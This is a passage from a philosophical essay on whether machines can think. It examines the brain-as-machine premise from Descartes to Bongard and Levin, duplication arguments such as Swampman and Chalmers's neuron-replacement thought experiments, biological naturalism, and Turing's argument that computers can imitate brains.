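Some critics worry that philosophers use the word "mechanism" so broadly that everything is one. In reply, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists things that are not mechanisms, including idle objects, mere correlations and, more surprisingly, inferences. Some mechanisms carry out inferences, but something counts as an inference because of a logical relation between its premises and its conclusion. The wiring of a calculator explains why it displays 4 when someone enters 2 + 2, but not why 2 + 2 equals 4. Likewise, a complete account of how neurons take a person from one belief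 to another would not show whether the second belief follows from the first. A mechanism can still reason, but we cannot judge how well it reasons from its workings alone.

### Descartes and La Mettrie

The idea that living bodies are machines owes most to René Descartes. According to *Organisms*, by the philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson (2013), people had compared animals to machines since antiquity, but Descartes thought that animals really *are* machines. He considered them far more intricate than anything people can make, but different only in degree. In his *Treatise on Man* he described imaginary automata that God had made to resemble human beings, to show that nobody could tell the human body from a perfectly designed automaton. In a later work he directly called the human body a machine.

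Descartes made an exception for human reason, which he attributed to an immaterial soul. He thought that people could tell a machine in human form from a real human because it could not reply sensibly to whatever they said to it. It would also fail at some tasks however well it did at others, since it would need a special arrangement of parts for each one, whereas reason can deal with any situation. Descartes could therefore accept that the brain is a machine and still reject (3), because he did not believe that the brain reasons.

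The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie rejected the exception in *Man a Machine* (1747). He held that humans differ from other animals only in degree and that the state of the mind depends on the state of the body, so there is no need for a separate soul. If he was right, a human is a machine that thinks, and (3) follows immediately.

La Mettrie described the human body as a machine that winds its own springs, which no clock of his time could do. He removed the soul from his account partly by broadening the idea of a machine to include abilities that existing machines lacked.

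According to Nicholson, biologists have likened organisms to the most advanced machines of each age: clocks in the seventeenth century, steam engines in the eighteenth, chemical factories in the nineteenth and computers in the twentieth. This history is a reason to be wary of the latest comparison, but it doesn't show that all the comparisons were mistaken. Animals do get energy from fuel, as steam engines do, and this remained true after newer machines replaced steam engines.

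### Why organisms might not be machines

In 1790 Immanuel Kant argued that living things have a kind of organisation that a watch lacks. One wheel of a watch moves another but does not produce it, and a watch cannot replace a missing part. The parts of a tree produce and maintain one another. Kant called such a thing an "organised and self-organising being". According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, philosophers who explain biological purposes by self-maintenance often cite this phrase as a forerunner of their view. Kant himself did not think natural science could explain those purposes.

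Nicholson develops this contrast into a case against treating organisms as machines. He grants that both are physical systems that obey the laws of nature, turn energy into work, have different kinds of parts and operate towards some end. He thinks the most important difference is whose end they serve. A machine serves its maker or user, while an organism acts to keep itself going. In an example he borrows from another philosopher, an elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, but the pump in an air conditioner circulates coolant for the good of the air conditioner's owner.

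Several other differences are connected with this one. People assemble a machine from existing parts, while the parts of an animal develop together from an embryo. A machine keeps the same parts unless somebody changes them, but an animal constantly replaces the material it is made of. We can switch a machine off and store it, whereas an organism that stops working altogether soon decomposes.

Nicholson also cites experiments from the 1940s on newt embryos with abnormal numbers of chromosomes. Embryos with more sets of chromosomes had fewer but larger cells. In normal embryos, which have two sets, a ring of three to five cells formed the wall of a duct in the kidney. Embryos with one set needed five to eight cells, and those with five sets needed only one to three, which stretched to form the ring. Yet the duct was always the same size. A wheel built from parts twice as large would be larger,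 so in this respect the newt is unlike an ordinary machine.

One objection is that some machines also seem to pursue goals of their own. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature, and a torpedo can steer towards a ship. Nicholson replies that similar behaviour can have very different causes. Jacques de Vaucanson's eighteenth-century mechanical duck appeared to eat and digest grain, but an examination after his death revealed that he had loaded it with fake excrement beforehand. A thermostat really does regulate temperature, but it continues to exist when it is off, so its activity isn't directed at its own preservation.

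The machine premise is about the brain, which is part of an organism and not a whole one, so this argument weakens the premise less than one might expect. Nicholson accepts that the parts of an organism, considered separately, do resemble machines, because something outside them, the rest of the organism, produces and maintains them, and they serve its ends. He thinks this is why biologists have learned so much by treating organs as machines.

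Nicholson's view does cause trouble for the version of the argument that starts from the whole human being. That version avoids the objection that people think and brains don't, but it needs the premise that a person is a machine, which Nicholson denies.

The brain is not a perfect match for a machine. Nobody assembles it from finished neurons, and it can reorganise itself after damage, whereas a watch that has lost a wheel does not recover. The mathematician John von Neumann, who used the comparison with machines in his theory of self-reproducing automata, noted that if you remove the part of a brain that performs some function, another part may take over that function. For example, the monkey regained its ability to judge motion within a week.

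Nicholson's argument also doesn't count against (5), which is about artefacts. He does not think it matters much that machines are artificial and organisms are not. If biologists built a living system from scratch and it then maintained itself, he would count it as acting on its own behalf. On his view there could be a thinking artefact that was not a machine. Whether only living things can be conscious is a separate question, and the fact that they maintain themselves does not settle it.

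### Bongard and Levin's reply

The roboticist Joshua Bongard and the biologist Michael Levin think that critics like Nicholson have an outdated picture of machines. Their paper *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021) discusses four features by which Nicholson defined machines in 2019. On his account, a machine has a clear specification, constrained behaviour and an efficient design, and people can stop it, take it apart and put it back together.

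They argue that modern machines increasingly lack these features. Engineers can specify how an artificial neural network is trained, but not everything the trained network will do, and looking at one of its connections reveals very little. Other machines are designed by evolutionary algorithms rather than by people. Such an algorithm starts with random designs, scores them, and replaces the worst with randomly altered copies of the survivors. Engineers have produced jet engines and robots this way. The results are often inefficient because, like animals, they inherit parts that duplicate one another's work.

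Bongard, Levin and their colleagues have used such an algorithm to design clusters of living frog cells. It searched in simulation for arrangements of skin and heart muscle cells that would move quickly, and the researchers then built the fastest ones by microsurgery. The clusters moved about, but they looked and behaved nothing like tadpoles, even though nobody had altered their DNA. It is hard to say whether they are organisms or machines, and Bongard and Levin conclude that there is no sharp line between the two.

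Bongard and Levin admit that living things and machines still differ in some ways. A tadpole's cells regulate their own chemistry while its facial organs move towards the arrangement of a frog's face, even if the organs start in the wrong places. Engineers do not yet build machines whose parts pursue their own goals at every scale in this way, though Bongard and Levin predict that they soon will.

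Bongard and Levin's reply works well against the 2019 list but less well against the argument about purposes. An evolved jet engine still exists to move aeroplanes, and people chose the standards by which the algorithm scored it. The frog-cell clusters are a better example, but they are made of cells that were already alive. Nicholson could say of them what he says of domestic animals, that they remain organisms even when people use them for human ends. Bongard and Levin have shown that machines are becoming more like living things, but not that living things are machines.

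They also propose a new definition, under which a machine is any system that both magnifies and at least partly automates an agent's ability to change the world. It should be made of parts several steps removed from raw materials, and result from rational design, evolution or both. They say this includes domestic plants and animals, but it's less clear that it includes the human brain. A sheepdog magnifies what a shepherd can already do, but without a brain there would be no agent whose abilities could be magnified.

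The definition also doesn't require a machine to be physical, so an algorithm can be one. Searle took the opposite view, that computation is not a machine process. If Bongard and Levin's usage caught on, "some machine thinks" would no longer even imply that something physical thinks.

In a later essay, *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin stopped looking for the correct answer and rejected both the claim that living things are machines and the claim that they are not. In his view, to call something a machine is to propose a way of dealing with it. An orthopaedic surgeon should treat a patient's body as a mechanical machine, but a psychotherapist should not, and we can only find out which approach works for a given purpose by trying.

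This is good advice for researchers, but it would make the argument much weaker. (2) would mean that it is sometimes useful to treat the brain as a machine, and (3) would mean that some things we can usefully treat as machines also think. Someone who denies that machines can think could accept both. We also don't have to go as far as Levin. Whether the corkscrew in a sodium channel turns when the voltage changes does not depend on anyone's purpose, even though different descriptions may suit different purposes.

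### Trivial or contested

The argument has a problem whichever sense of "machine" it uses. If the word has Searle's broad sense, the machine premise is almost true by definition, and (3) means little more than that some physical things think. If a machine is a designed device that serves somebody else's purposes, (3) would be a surprising discovery, but the premise is contested and probably false, unless God designed our brains for some purpose of his own.

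It is easy to hide this problem by changing the meaning of "machine" halfway through the argument. We agree that the brain is a machine because it is obviously a physical system that does things, but when we conclude that machines can think, we are picturing a robot or a digital computer.

| What "machine" means | Is the brain one? | What (3) would say | What we could infer from it |
|---|---|---|---|
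| A physical system that performs functions | Yes, almost by definition | Some physical thing thinks | Being physical does not rule out thought |
| An organised causal network, physical or not | Yes | Some causal network thinks | Almost nothing, since the network might include a soul |
| A mechanism of thought | Yes, if the causal premise is true | Something thinks because of what its physical parts do together | Thought can depend on physical parts and their organisation |
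| A designed device with a purpose from outside | Probably not | Some designed device thinks | That thinking devices are possible, but the brain would not be evidence for it |
| A system that magnifies and automates what an agent can do | Doubtful | Some such system thinks | Not even that the thinker is physical |
| Something that it is useful to treat as a machine | Yes, for some purposes | Some things we can usefully treat as machines think | Very little about what the thinker is |

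A defender of the argument can reply that the broad conclusion is not trivial, because if something physical thinks, thought does not need a non-physical ingredient. Many people have believed that it does need one, and Descartes and Eccles would have rejected (3) in this broad sense.

The reply is correct, but the definition of "machine" does not make the conclusion informative. Eccles never doubted that the brain is a physical system, and would have rejected (3) because he rejected the causal premise. We could start instead from the claim that a human being is a physical system, which is not trivial, because Descartes believed that a human being also has a soul. Either way, (3) rules out a soul only because one of the premises already does, and that premise needs support from the experiments or from the causal closure of the physical world.

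Even then, the conclusion rules out only the need for a separate soul, not the need for the non-physical properties that naturalistic dualists believe in.

The mechanism sense is the best choice for the argument. It is more informative than Searle's because it implies that thought depends on what a system's parts do together, which could not be true of a soul without parts. It also avoids the dispute over whether organisms are machines, since Nicholson agrees that biologists can explain living things by their mechanisms without regarding them as machines. Its drawbacks are that the premise then has to include the causal premise, and that nobody can yet fully describe how the mechanism produces experience.

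If someone still refuses to call a mechanism a machine, we can reword (3) as "some mechanism thinks". (5) does not depend on the word "machine", because the duplication premise is about causal powers. Someone who is sure that the brain is not a machine can still ask whether people could build something else with the causal powers that let the brain produce thought.

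## Whether a built brain would think

The duplication premise, (4), is easiest to believe of an exact copy. Suppose engineers copied a human being molecule for molecule, with every neuron in the same state as the original's. The copy would think, by Searle's rule that the same causes have the same effects. But the rule holds only if nothing outside the copied thing contributes to the effect, as oxygen does when a match lights.

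The known laws of physics apply to a thing's current state, regardless of how it reached that state. A law under which a grown brain had experiences but an identical assembled copy did not would be unlike any of them. So we have good reason to expect the copy to behave like the original and feel what it feels. But a person grown in a laboratory might not count as something people had built, and a copy with no past might not have thoughts *about* anything.

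### A person reared from one cell

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, had to decide which machines could play his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for human in typed conversation. He wanted to allow every kind of engineering, including experimental methods that produced machines their builders could not explain, but to exclude people born in the usual way. He suggested requiring the engineers to be all of one sex, but thought this would not be enough, because a complete individual could probably be reared from a single skin cell. He thought this would deserve "the very highest praise", but that we would not be inclined to call it constructing a thinking machine. He therefore stopped trying to allow every technique and admitted only digital computers.

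Turing did not doubt that the reared person would think, but he questioned whether rearing them counted as "constructing" them. Engineers who rear someone from a cell start the process and let the cell do the rest. They need to know no more than parents do about how brains produce thought, so their success would add very little to what we already know from ordinary births about which thinking things people can build. We would learn much more from molecule-by-molecule assembly, because the builders would have put every part in its place. Making only the first cell from chemicals and letting it grow would be an intermediate case, and whether to call the result an artefact would be partly a choice of words.

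Turing's solution was reasonable for a parlour game, but it replaced a question like (5) with one like (7). His rules exclude an artificial nervous system made of real neurons, which is the clearest example of a thinking artefact that anyone has proposed.

### A copy without a past

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp, destroying him and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into his molecular duplicate. The duplicate, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and talks just as Davidson did, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson nevertheless denied that Swampman had any thoughts or meant anything by its words.

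His reason was that what people mean depends partly on their past. A man's word "house" refers to houses because he learned it around houses, and Swampman has never learned anything. It also cannot recognise a friend, because it has never met one.

This does not contradict the rule that the same causes have the same effects. A copy of a banknote may match the original exactly and still not be money, because being money depends on who issued the note. If whether a thought is about Paris also depends on its history, a copy of the brain's present state leaves out part of what makes the thought about Paris.

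Searle would have denied that history matters so much. In *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*, Whitmer quotes him as saying that the content of a thought depends, in one important sense, on how the brain is working rather than on what the outside world does to it. Someone can be in the same mental state whether they see a tree or hallucinate one. Whitmer infers that even an isolated brain in a vat could have thoughts about trees, and if that is right, so can Swampman. But hallucinations are weak evidence for this, since people who hallucinate trees have usually seen real ones.

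Another reply is to accept Davidson's view of meaning but deny that it applies to experience. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) considered the idea that someone born in the Southern Hemisphere might see green where a physically identical twin born in the North sees red. He could not refute it, but he pointed out that the distant past would then have to affect present experience without acting through anything in the person's body or surroundings. That is hard to believe. So Swampman would probably feel pain if it were injured, even if its words meant nothing.

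The case is also less of a threat to (5) than it seems, because an engineered copy would not be a coincidence. Engineers who copied John's brain would put the copy's neurons in a certain state because John's were in that state, and John's would be in that state partly because he had been to Paris. A chain of causes would connect the city to the copy's belief, just as a photocopied letter can still carry news from the person who wrote the original. An artificial brain that wasn't copied from anyone could acquire a history by living in the world for a few years. So even if Davidson was right about meaning, a thinking artefact would still be possible, though its builder might have to copy an existing brain or wait for a new one to acquire a history.

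### Equal causal powers

An exact copy of a brain has all the brain's powers, whether or not thought requires them. To judge whether a less exact copy would think, we need to know which powers thought requires. Searle took as a premise that brain processes are enough to produce intentionality, and thought it followed trivially that anything else that produces it must have causal powers equal to the brain's. He compared this to a diesel engine, which must match a petrol engine's power to drive a car as fast.

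*Can a Machine Think?* (1997) explains what is wrong with the comparison. Suppose two identical cars are each travelling at 75 miles an hour, and we find that one has an engine that can produce 200 horsepower. We can conclude that the other car needs no more than 200 horsepower to go that fast, but not that it has that much, because the first engine may have had power to spare. In the same way, if brains cause minds, nothing more powerful than a brain is needed to produce a mind, but something less powerful might do.

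Searle's premise that anything with all the brain's powers would think does not imply that a thinker must have all those powers.

The claim is trivial only if "equal" means equal in the ability to produce thought. Whatever produces thought must have powers sufficient to produce it, just as any engine that drives the car at 75 must be able to drive it at 75. Searle probably meant this. In a 1982 passage that Whitmer quotes, he said that a thinking system might use a different chemistry, but "it would have to be able to cause what the brain causes". The dispute over the word "trivial" continued in the journal that had published the original paper, with MacQueen's *Not a trivial consequence* (1990) and Searle's reply, *The causal powers of the brain: The necessity of sufficiency* (1990). Searle's subtitle describes the weak claim, that a thinker necessarily has powers sufficient for thought.

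On that reading the claim is true, but it does not specify which materials or processes could have the powers, so we cannot infer from it that silicon lacks them.

Whitmer tried to make the claim more informative by proposing that having the brain's causal powers means having parts that work in the same or an analogous way. The brain's parts interact through electrochemical currents, so he concluded that another system will have the same intentional states *only if* its parts interact electrically in an analogous way. But this repeats the mistake about the engines, since he infers a necessary condition for intentional states from premises that give only a sufficient one. He also allowed that magnetic or optical interactions might do just as well, which largely undermines the electrical requirement.

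### Replacing the neurons one at a time

Whitmer also imagined replacing every neuron in a brain with a silicon chip that had the same inputs and outputs. He expected the person's intentional states to survive, because the causal relations among the parts would be intact, and he thought Searle would agree. This is an argument for functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of its causal role, whatever material fills that role.

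Chalmers developed the most detailed version of the argument. He defined a system's functional organisation by how many parts it has, what states each part can be in, and how each part's state depends on the earlier states of all the parts and on inputs from outside. He argued that if a system is conscious, any system with the same organisation at a fine enough grain has exactly the same kind of experiences, a principle he called *organisational invariance*. The grain is fine enough if the organisation at that level determines how the system would behave in every situation. He thought the level of neurons would probably be fine enough for the brain.

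His claim is about what the laws of nature allow, and (5) is best read the same way. He was not trying to show that an unconscious duplicate is a contradiction.

#### Fading qualia

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience *qualia*. Chalmers imagines a silicon duplicate of a man, which he calls Robot, with exactly the man's functional organisation but no qualia. Surgeons could in principle turn the man into Robot in very small steps.

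The surgeons begin by replacing one neuron with a chip. Tiny devices convert the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital ones, the chip computes a response, and other devices convert that response into the signals the neuron would have sent. When the surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron, the two chips can communicate digitally, so the surgeons can remove the converters between them. As they continue, converters remain only at the edges of a growing region of silicon, until the brain contains no neurons. The man behaves normally throughout, because each chip does exactly what the neuron it replaced did.

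If he had experiences at the start and has none at the end, they either vanished at one step or faded gradually. Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that they vanished at one step, because surgeons could then switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping a single neuron, or even a few molecules. No known fundamental law has a sudden jump of that kind. Even where small changes in nature have large effects, there are intermediate cases.

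Suppose the experiences faded. Chalmers imagines a man partway through the change, called Joe, at a basketball game. With his original brain, Joe would see bright red and yellow uniforms, hear shouting fans and have a throbbing headache. Instead he sees a tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and feels only a twinge. But his functional organisation has not changed, so he still exclaims at the bright colours and complains about his head. He is conscious, rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing.

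Chalmers admits that this involves no contradiction, but finds it hard to believe. Some patients who have gone blind insist that they can see, but their reasoning is impaired, while Joe reasons as well as anybody. When we grow drowsy, our experience fades, but so does our ability to tell things apart. Chalmers concludes that experience most probably does not fade during the replacement, and that Robot is conscious.

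#### Dancing qualia

This does not show that Robot has the *same* experiences as the man. Robot might see blue where the man sees red, and the men in between might see various purples without being wrong about how vivid their experiences are.

To rule this out, Chalmers compares the brain when it is 0, 10, 20 per cent silicon, and so on up to 100. Red and blue are too different to be ten unnoticeable steps apart, so at least two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably. Now suppose surgeons take the brain at the earlier of these stages and install a copy of the silicon circuit that only the later one has. They keep the neurons it would replace and add a switch between the two. The man looks at an apple and sees red. When somebody flips the switch, he sees blue, or at least a noticeably different colour, and the colour changes again with each further flip.

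But he can't notice, because both circuits affect the rest of his brain in exactly the same way. He won't jump, hesitate or mention it, however closely he is watching the apple. Chalmers finds this much harder to accept than Joe's mistake. He adds that if it could happen, it might be happening to all of us now, because the molecules in our neurons are always changing in ways that make no difference to what the neurons do.

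The steps have to be fairly small, because a switch that replaced half the brain might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the new one. The argument does not rule out very slight differences, such as between two neighbouring shades of red, which nobody would expect to notice.

#### What the replacement has to preserve

The Oxford philosopher Stephen Law put forward a simpler version in 2026. According to NDTV, he imagined tiny devices gradually replacing all your neurons over a year, and asked whether you would notice your consciousness fading. He compared the change to fitting a new carburettor, which can be made of anything as long as it takes in petrol and air and delivers them to the engine. But delivering that mixture is all a carburettor has to do, and the two sides disagree about whether neurons likewise contribute to experience only by taking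 in signals and passing them on. Not noticing the replacement would also prove little, because if the devices did exactly what your neurons did, you would say you had noticed nothing whether or not your experience had faded.

Both versions assume that the new parts preserve function exactly. Chalmers recognises that perhaps no silicon part can do this, but says that his principle would still be true, because it applies only to systems that have the same organisation. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is consistent with a world in which only neurons, glia (the brain's other main type of cell) and similar materials can have the organisation that consciousness requires.

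The argument therefore shows at most that a silicon brain would be conscious if silicon could do everything relevant that neurons do. To support the claim that it could, Chalmers says that we already have artificial arms and legs and can see no reason in principle why there could not be artificial neurons. The comparison with limbs gives little support, since people who lose an arm keep everything that produces their experience.

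### Whether experience could change without anyone noticing

Searle described a similar operation in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. In one outcome he considered, your experience shrinks as the silicon spreads through your brain, but your behaviour stays the same. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your voice, out of your control, saying that you see something red.

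Chalmers answers that nothing in the brain could be having these new thoughts. The remaining neurons are doing what they did when the patient was calmly looking at something red. The chips are doing what the old neurons did, and Searle would hardly want to say that silicon was producing the patient's horror. If the patient is horrified although no process in the brain has changed, the horror must belong to something like a disembodied mind.

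This is a good answer to the story as Searle told it, but he could have left out the patient's horror. The patient would then, like Joe, sincerely believe that his experience was normal. Searle also considered that the operation might gradually paralyse the patient. In that case the chips would not have preserved the brain's function, and the argument would not apply.

The critics who accept Joe find him less strange than Chalmers does. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that it is not at all absurd for introspection to miss a real change in experience if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals from the back. Seth, a neuroscientist, reports in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that the philosopher Ned Block objected in 2019 that the argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on the material,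 something would happen to it during the replacement, though the person might not notice. Seth adds that people's experience can change without their experiencing the change. People sometimes miss surprisingly large changes in a scene in front of them.

Such mistakes usually happen when people are attending to something else, so they don't show that someone could stare at an apple and miss its change from red to blue. But Chalmers's own evidence, that people generally notice when their experience changes a lot, has a weakness. In every ordinary case, the change in experience comes with a change in how the brain is working, which leads people to say "it's gone blue". In his thought experiment, experience changes without that change in how the brain is working, yet he still relies on people noticing.

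He goes too far when he imagines carrying out the experiment. He says that he would report a constant red, become more convinced than ever that function determines experience, and have evidence that would be hard to dispute. But if R is his report, then

P(R | his experience stayed the same) = P(R | his experience danced) = 1

because the two circuits would make him say the same thing in either case. The report could not favour one hypothesis over the other. What remains of the argument is a reason to prefer the simpler view, on which experience and people's judgements about it stay together. That counts for something, but much less than an experiment would.

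### Whether a neuron's work can be separated from its life

Other critics doubt that the replacement could begin. Seth defends the view that only living systems can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. This view is now often called *biological naturalism*. Searle, who introduced the term, used it for the view that brain processes cause and realise mental states. His view does not limit consciousness to living things.

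Seth collects evidence that neurons do much more than influence each other by firing. If that were all they did, a chip that fired at the right moments could replace one. One example, from the philosopher Rosa Cao, is nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons but passes freely through cell membranes instead of crossing at a synapse. A silicon replacement would have to detect it at an impractically large number of places. Seth also cites research suggesting that neurons sometimes fire to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds. If so, some of their firing helps keep them alive as well as sending signals to other cells.

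Cao's explanation is that nothing in evolution required the brain's functions to stay separate from its chemistry. An engineer may design a computer so that programs run the same way on different hardware, but natural selection preserves whatever works, and later parts come to depend on accidental features of earlier ones. A replacement that copied only the neurons' firing would sooner or later behave differently, and there would then be no reason to expect experience to stay the same.

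These examples show that artificial neurons would be very hard to make, but not that the laws of nature rule them out. A chip has no oxygen damage to avoid, but it could still send the protective signals at the right times by tracking what the neuron's chemistry would have been. Chalmers already allows for glia, chemical signals and parts smaller than neurons. Seth replies that we can't learn much about the actual world by "just imagining" things that we have good reason to think its laws forbid. This is fair, but he would first have to show that the laws do forbid them. He doesn't claim that much, and says that his arguments make silicon consciousness less plausible without disproving it.

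Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher who writes about animal minds, told Nautilus (*Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn't Human-Like?*, 2026) that people tend to think of a nervous system as just a network of cells that excite or quiet one another. Brains also have slower, more diffuse electrical rhythms, of the kind an EEG records. There is evidence that these rhythms are involved in attention in both fruit flies and people, so he suspects they are more than a by-product. He thinks consciousness needs both the right organisation and physically special hardware.

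If the brain's electrical rhythms are part of how it works, a wiring diagram of every neuron and synapse would be incomplete. Chips that reproduced the connections would also have to produce the brain's electrical fields and respond to them. That would be harder to build, but electrical rhythms don't seem to require living cells. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith makes the more biological proposal that subjective experience is based in cognitive processes that are themselves part of a metabolism. A chip would lack such processes even if it reproduced all the rhythms.

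Seth reaches a similar view from a theory that what we perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of the signals it receives. Some of these signals come from inside the body, and guesses about them serve mainly to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. He thinks emotions and moods come from these guesses, which would explain why they feel good or bad. Every cell also keeps itself alive, maintaining itself in a way that ordinary machines do not. So he sees no level at which the "substrate" stops and the mind begins.

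This may well explain why our experiences are as they are, since we are animals that have to stay alive, but it does not show that everything with experiences has to be alive. Someone could accept the whole account of emotion and still think that a system with nothing to regulate might see colours.

Neither view rules out (5). Seth treats a physically identical replica as the extreme case of building something like a brain, and says that implementing the brain's mechanisms in enough detail will produce consciousness. He also allows that life need not be based on carbon, so his arguments don't rule out consciousness in an artificial organism that maintains itself.

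### Block's "meat machines"

Block returned to the question in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026), using fragility as an example. Glass and cast iron are both fragile because they break when hit. Glass breaks because its molecules have no regular arrangement, and cast iron because it contains tiny cracks. Breaking when hit is the *role*, and the disordered molecules or the cracks are the *realisers*. Functionalists take consciousness to be a role. Block thinks it may also depend on the realisers, and suggests electrochemical signalling as one that might matter.

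The example makes the distinction clear, but it does not support Block's side. Anything that breaks easily is fragile, whatever it is made of. For Block to be right, "conscious" would have to be more like "glass", which applies only to things with the right inner make-up, than like "fragile", and functionalists will deny that it is.

Block's evidence comes from evolution. Comb jellies, which probably branched off before all other living animals, have an almost entirely electrical nervous system, with chemical synapses only where it meets the senses. The animals that are good candidates for consciousness, from insects to mammals, all combine electrical and chemical signals, so the chemistry may be needed for experience. But Block also considers another explanation, that chemical synapses may simply have made animals better at learning and at holding back responses, and that intelligence or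 consciousness may have followed from that. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single early branch of the animal kingdom.

Somebody might also say that the chemistry is just more computation at a smaller scale. *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post about the paper, reports Block's answer that at some lower level we reach something that is not a computation. That is surely true, but it is also true of a pocket calculator, and nobody thinks the metal in its circuits affects its sums. Block needs a reason to think that consciousness depends on the lower level when arithmetic does not.

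He does not insist on living tissue, and he accepts that the particular ions in our brains, such as sodium and potassium, are not essential. He also asks about the prospects for artificial systems that work electrochemically. If somebody built one, his hypothesis would give no reason to deny that it was conscious. The hypothesis is a much stronger objection to consciousness in silicon chips than it is to (5).

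### The demand for testable claims

Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, argue that a biological naturalist has to choose between two views. On the first, which they call Type A, an artificial system could process information exactly as the brain does but would not be conscious, because it would not be biological. They illustrate this with a logic gate, which people can build from electrical circuits or water pipes. Both versions compute the same thing, but their inner workings differ, and on this view consciousness depends on the inner workings. On the second view, Type B, biology matters because it lets brains process information in ways that nothing else can.

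Some people think that no experiment could support the view that biology matters in itself. Suppose surgeons replace a part of a patient's brain that is crucial for consciousness with a chip that does the same processing. The patient will behave as before, pass the same tests and insist that he is conscious. If the chip has destroyed his experience, nobody will ever find out, because tests of consciousness depend in the end on what people say and do.

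Klatzmann and Doerig compare this with a real case, in which electrodes in a blind patient's visual cortex made him see simple shapes or lights. They say that someone who thinks biology matters in itself would always have to doubt his reports, because the implant is not biological. That is unfair, because the implant stimulated his neurons rather than replacing them, so the living tissue was still there to produce the experience.

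Klatzmann and Doerig's main argument is sound, but it also applies to functionalists. If the chip patient's reports could not show that he had lost his experience, they could not show that he had kept it either, so the functionalist claim that he is conscious is just as hard to test. Klatzmann and Doerig acknowledge that the biological view could in principle be true. Since both views predict the same reports, we would have to choose between them for other reasons, such as simplicity.

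The view that biology matters because of what it enables brains to do is easier to test. According to Klatzmann and Doerig, its supporters have to identify a feature that is both unique to biology and important for consciousness, and nobody has yet shown that any feature is both. For example, experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their dendrites, but nobody has shown that an artificial device couldn't combine signals the same way. Other features may be extremely difficult to build into a machine, but we lack evidence that consciousness depends on them. Supporters who point out that cells rebuild themselves and computers do not must also explain what this allows a brain to do, and how a person's experience would change without it.

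### Which property, and which materials

To test whether Godfrey-Smith's rhythms matter to experience, for example, experimenters would have to weaken a rhythm, leave the firing of individual neurons as nearly unchanged as possible, and ask people what they experienced. If people reported a difference, this would be evidence that the rhythm mattered. But it would also show that the rhythm affected what people said, and so was part of how the brain worked. A functionalist could then include the rhythm in the organisation that a replacement must preserve.

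The same will be true of any property that affects what people can report. So a biological naturalist who finds the property that matters must also show that no other material can have it. Showing that the property is hard to reproduce in another material is not enough, since there was a time when no one could build an artificial heart either. If he says instead that the property matters without affecting anything a person does or reports, he can't hope to test his view.

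Even if Chalmers's principle is true, a functionalist who wants to infer that a silicon brain would think also has to show that silicon can do everything neurons do that matters, which may include responding to nitric oxide and to the brain's electrical fields. Nobody has yet replaced even one small circuit in a person's brain with a part that does all of this. Until someone does, we have much better reason to believe that a copy made of neurons would think than that a silicon copy would.

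## Whether a digital computer could do what the brain does

An artificial brain made of silicon neurons would be a network of parts that act on one another. A digital computer running a program that describes a brain has numbers in its memory that stand for the states of the neurons, but it contains no such network. According to the computing premise (6), the computer could still have the powers by which the brain produces thought.

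### Turing's argument from imitation

In his 1951 radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing argued for something close to this premise. He began with what he called the universality of digital computers, which is their ability to replace any other calculating machine, meaning any machine that takes in data and later prints out results. This excludes machines such as bulldozers, steam engines and telescopes. The programmer makes the computer work out what the other machine would print in the same circumstances, and then print that. Turing added that real brains, and human brains in particular, are a sort of machine. If so, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain.

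Turing said that people could reasonably challenge several of his assumptions, including that the brain is more like a calculator than a bulldozer. He thought this one was harmless because he was talking about mechanical versions of brains, not of "feet or jaws", but many of his later critics deny the assumption itself. A calculator turns signals into other signals, while a bulldozer has to move real earth. Turing's comparison is fair if the brain produces thought only by turning signals into other signals, but the brain is partly like a bulldozer if its chemistry or electricity also contributes to thought in some other way.

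He also assumed that one could, in principle, predict the brain's behaviour by calculation. Turing admitted that nobody knew how to do this, and that the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics made it impossible even in theory. Later in the talk, while discussing free will, he suggested connecting the computer to a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, so that its behaviour was partly random too. This helps with Eddington's objection, because the computer could then do the kind of thing a brain does, even if it would not do exactly what a particular brain was about to do. In his 1950 paper Turing made a similar point about a machine that calculates with continuous quantities and gives only approximate answers. When asked for the value of π, a digital computer can imitate such a machine by choosing at random among several numbers close to 3.14.

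The last assumption was that the computer has enough storage and speed. Turing guessed that imitating a human brain would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer, one of the few at the time, though existing machines might already be fast enough. The machine would not have to be more complicated, because the complexity would go into the program. He compared the programmers to people on a desert island who want to write a treatise on family life on Mars. They have too little paper, and would not know what to write if they had more. Lack of storage and programming knowledge limits what people can do at a given time, but it doesn't make such a machine physically impossible.

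Turing concluded only that a computer will behave like a real brain, though he did say that a computer that imitates a machine we can call a brain "will also be a brain". He later described "to think" as a shorter and less accurate way of saying "to imitate a brain". He also said that if people really have free will but nothing in their behaviour reveals it, even a machine that imitates them perfectly is "a mere sham". Someone who doubts that a computer could have experiences can likewise say that a perfect imitation might lack them.

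### What people can calculate and what nature can do

Turing's claim about calculating machines depends on the Church–Turing thesis, a well-supported idea named after him and the logician Alonzo Church. According to this thesis, a Turing machine can compute any function for which there is a rote procedure. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that reads and writes one symbol at a time according to fixed rules.

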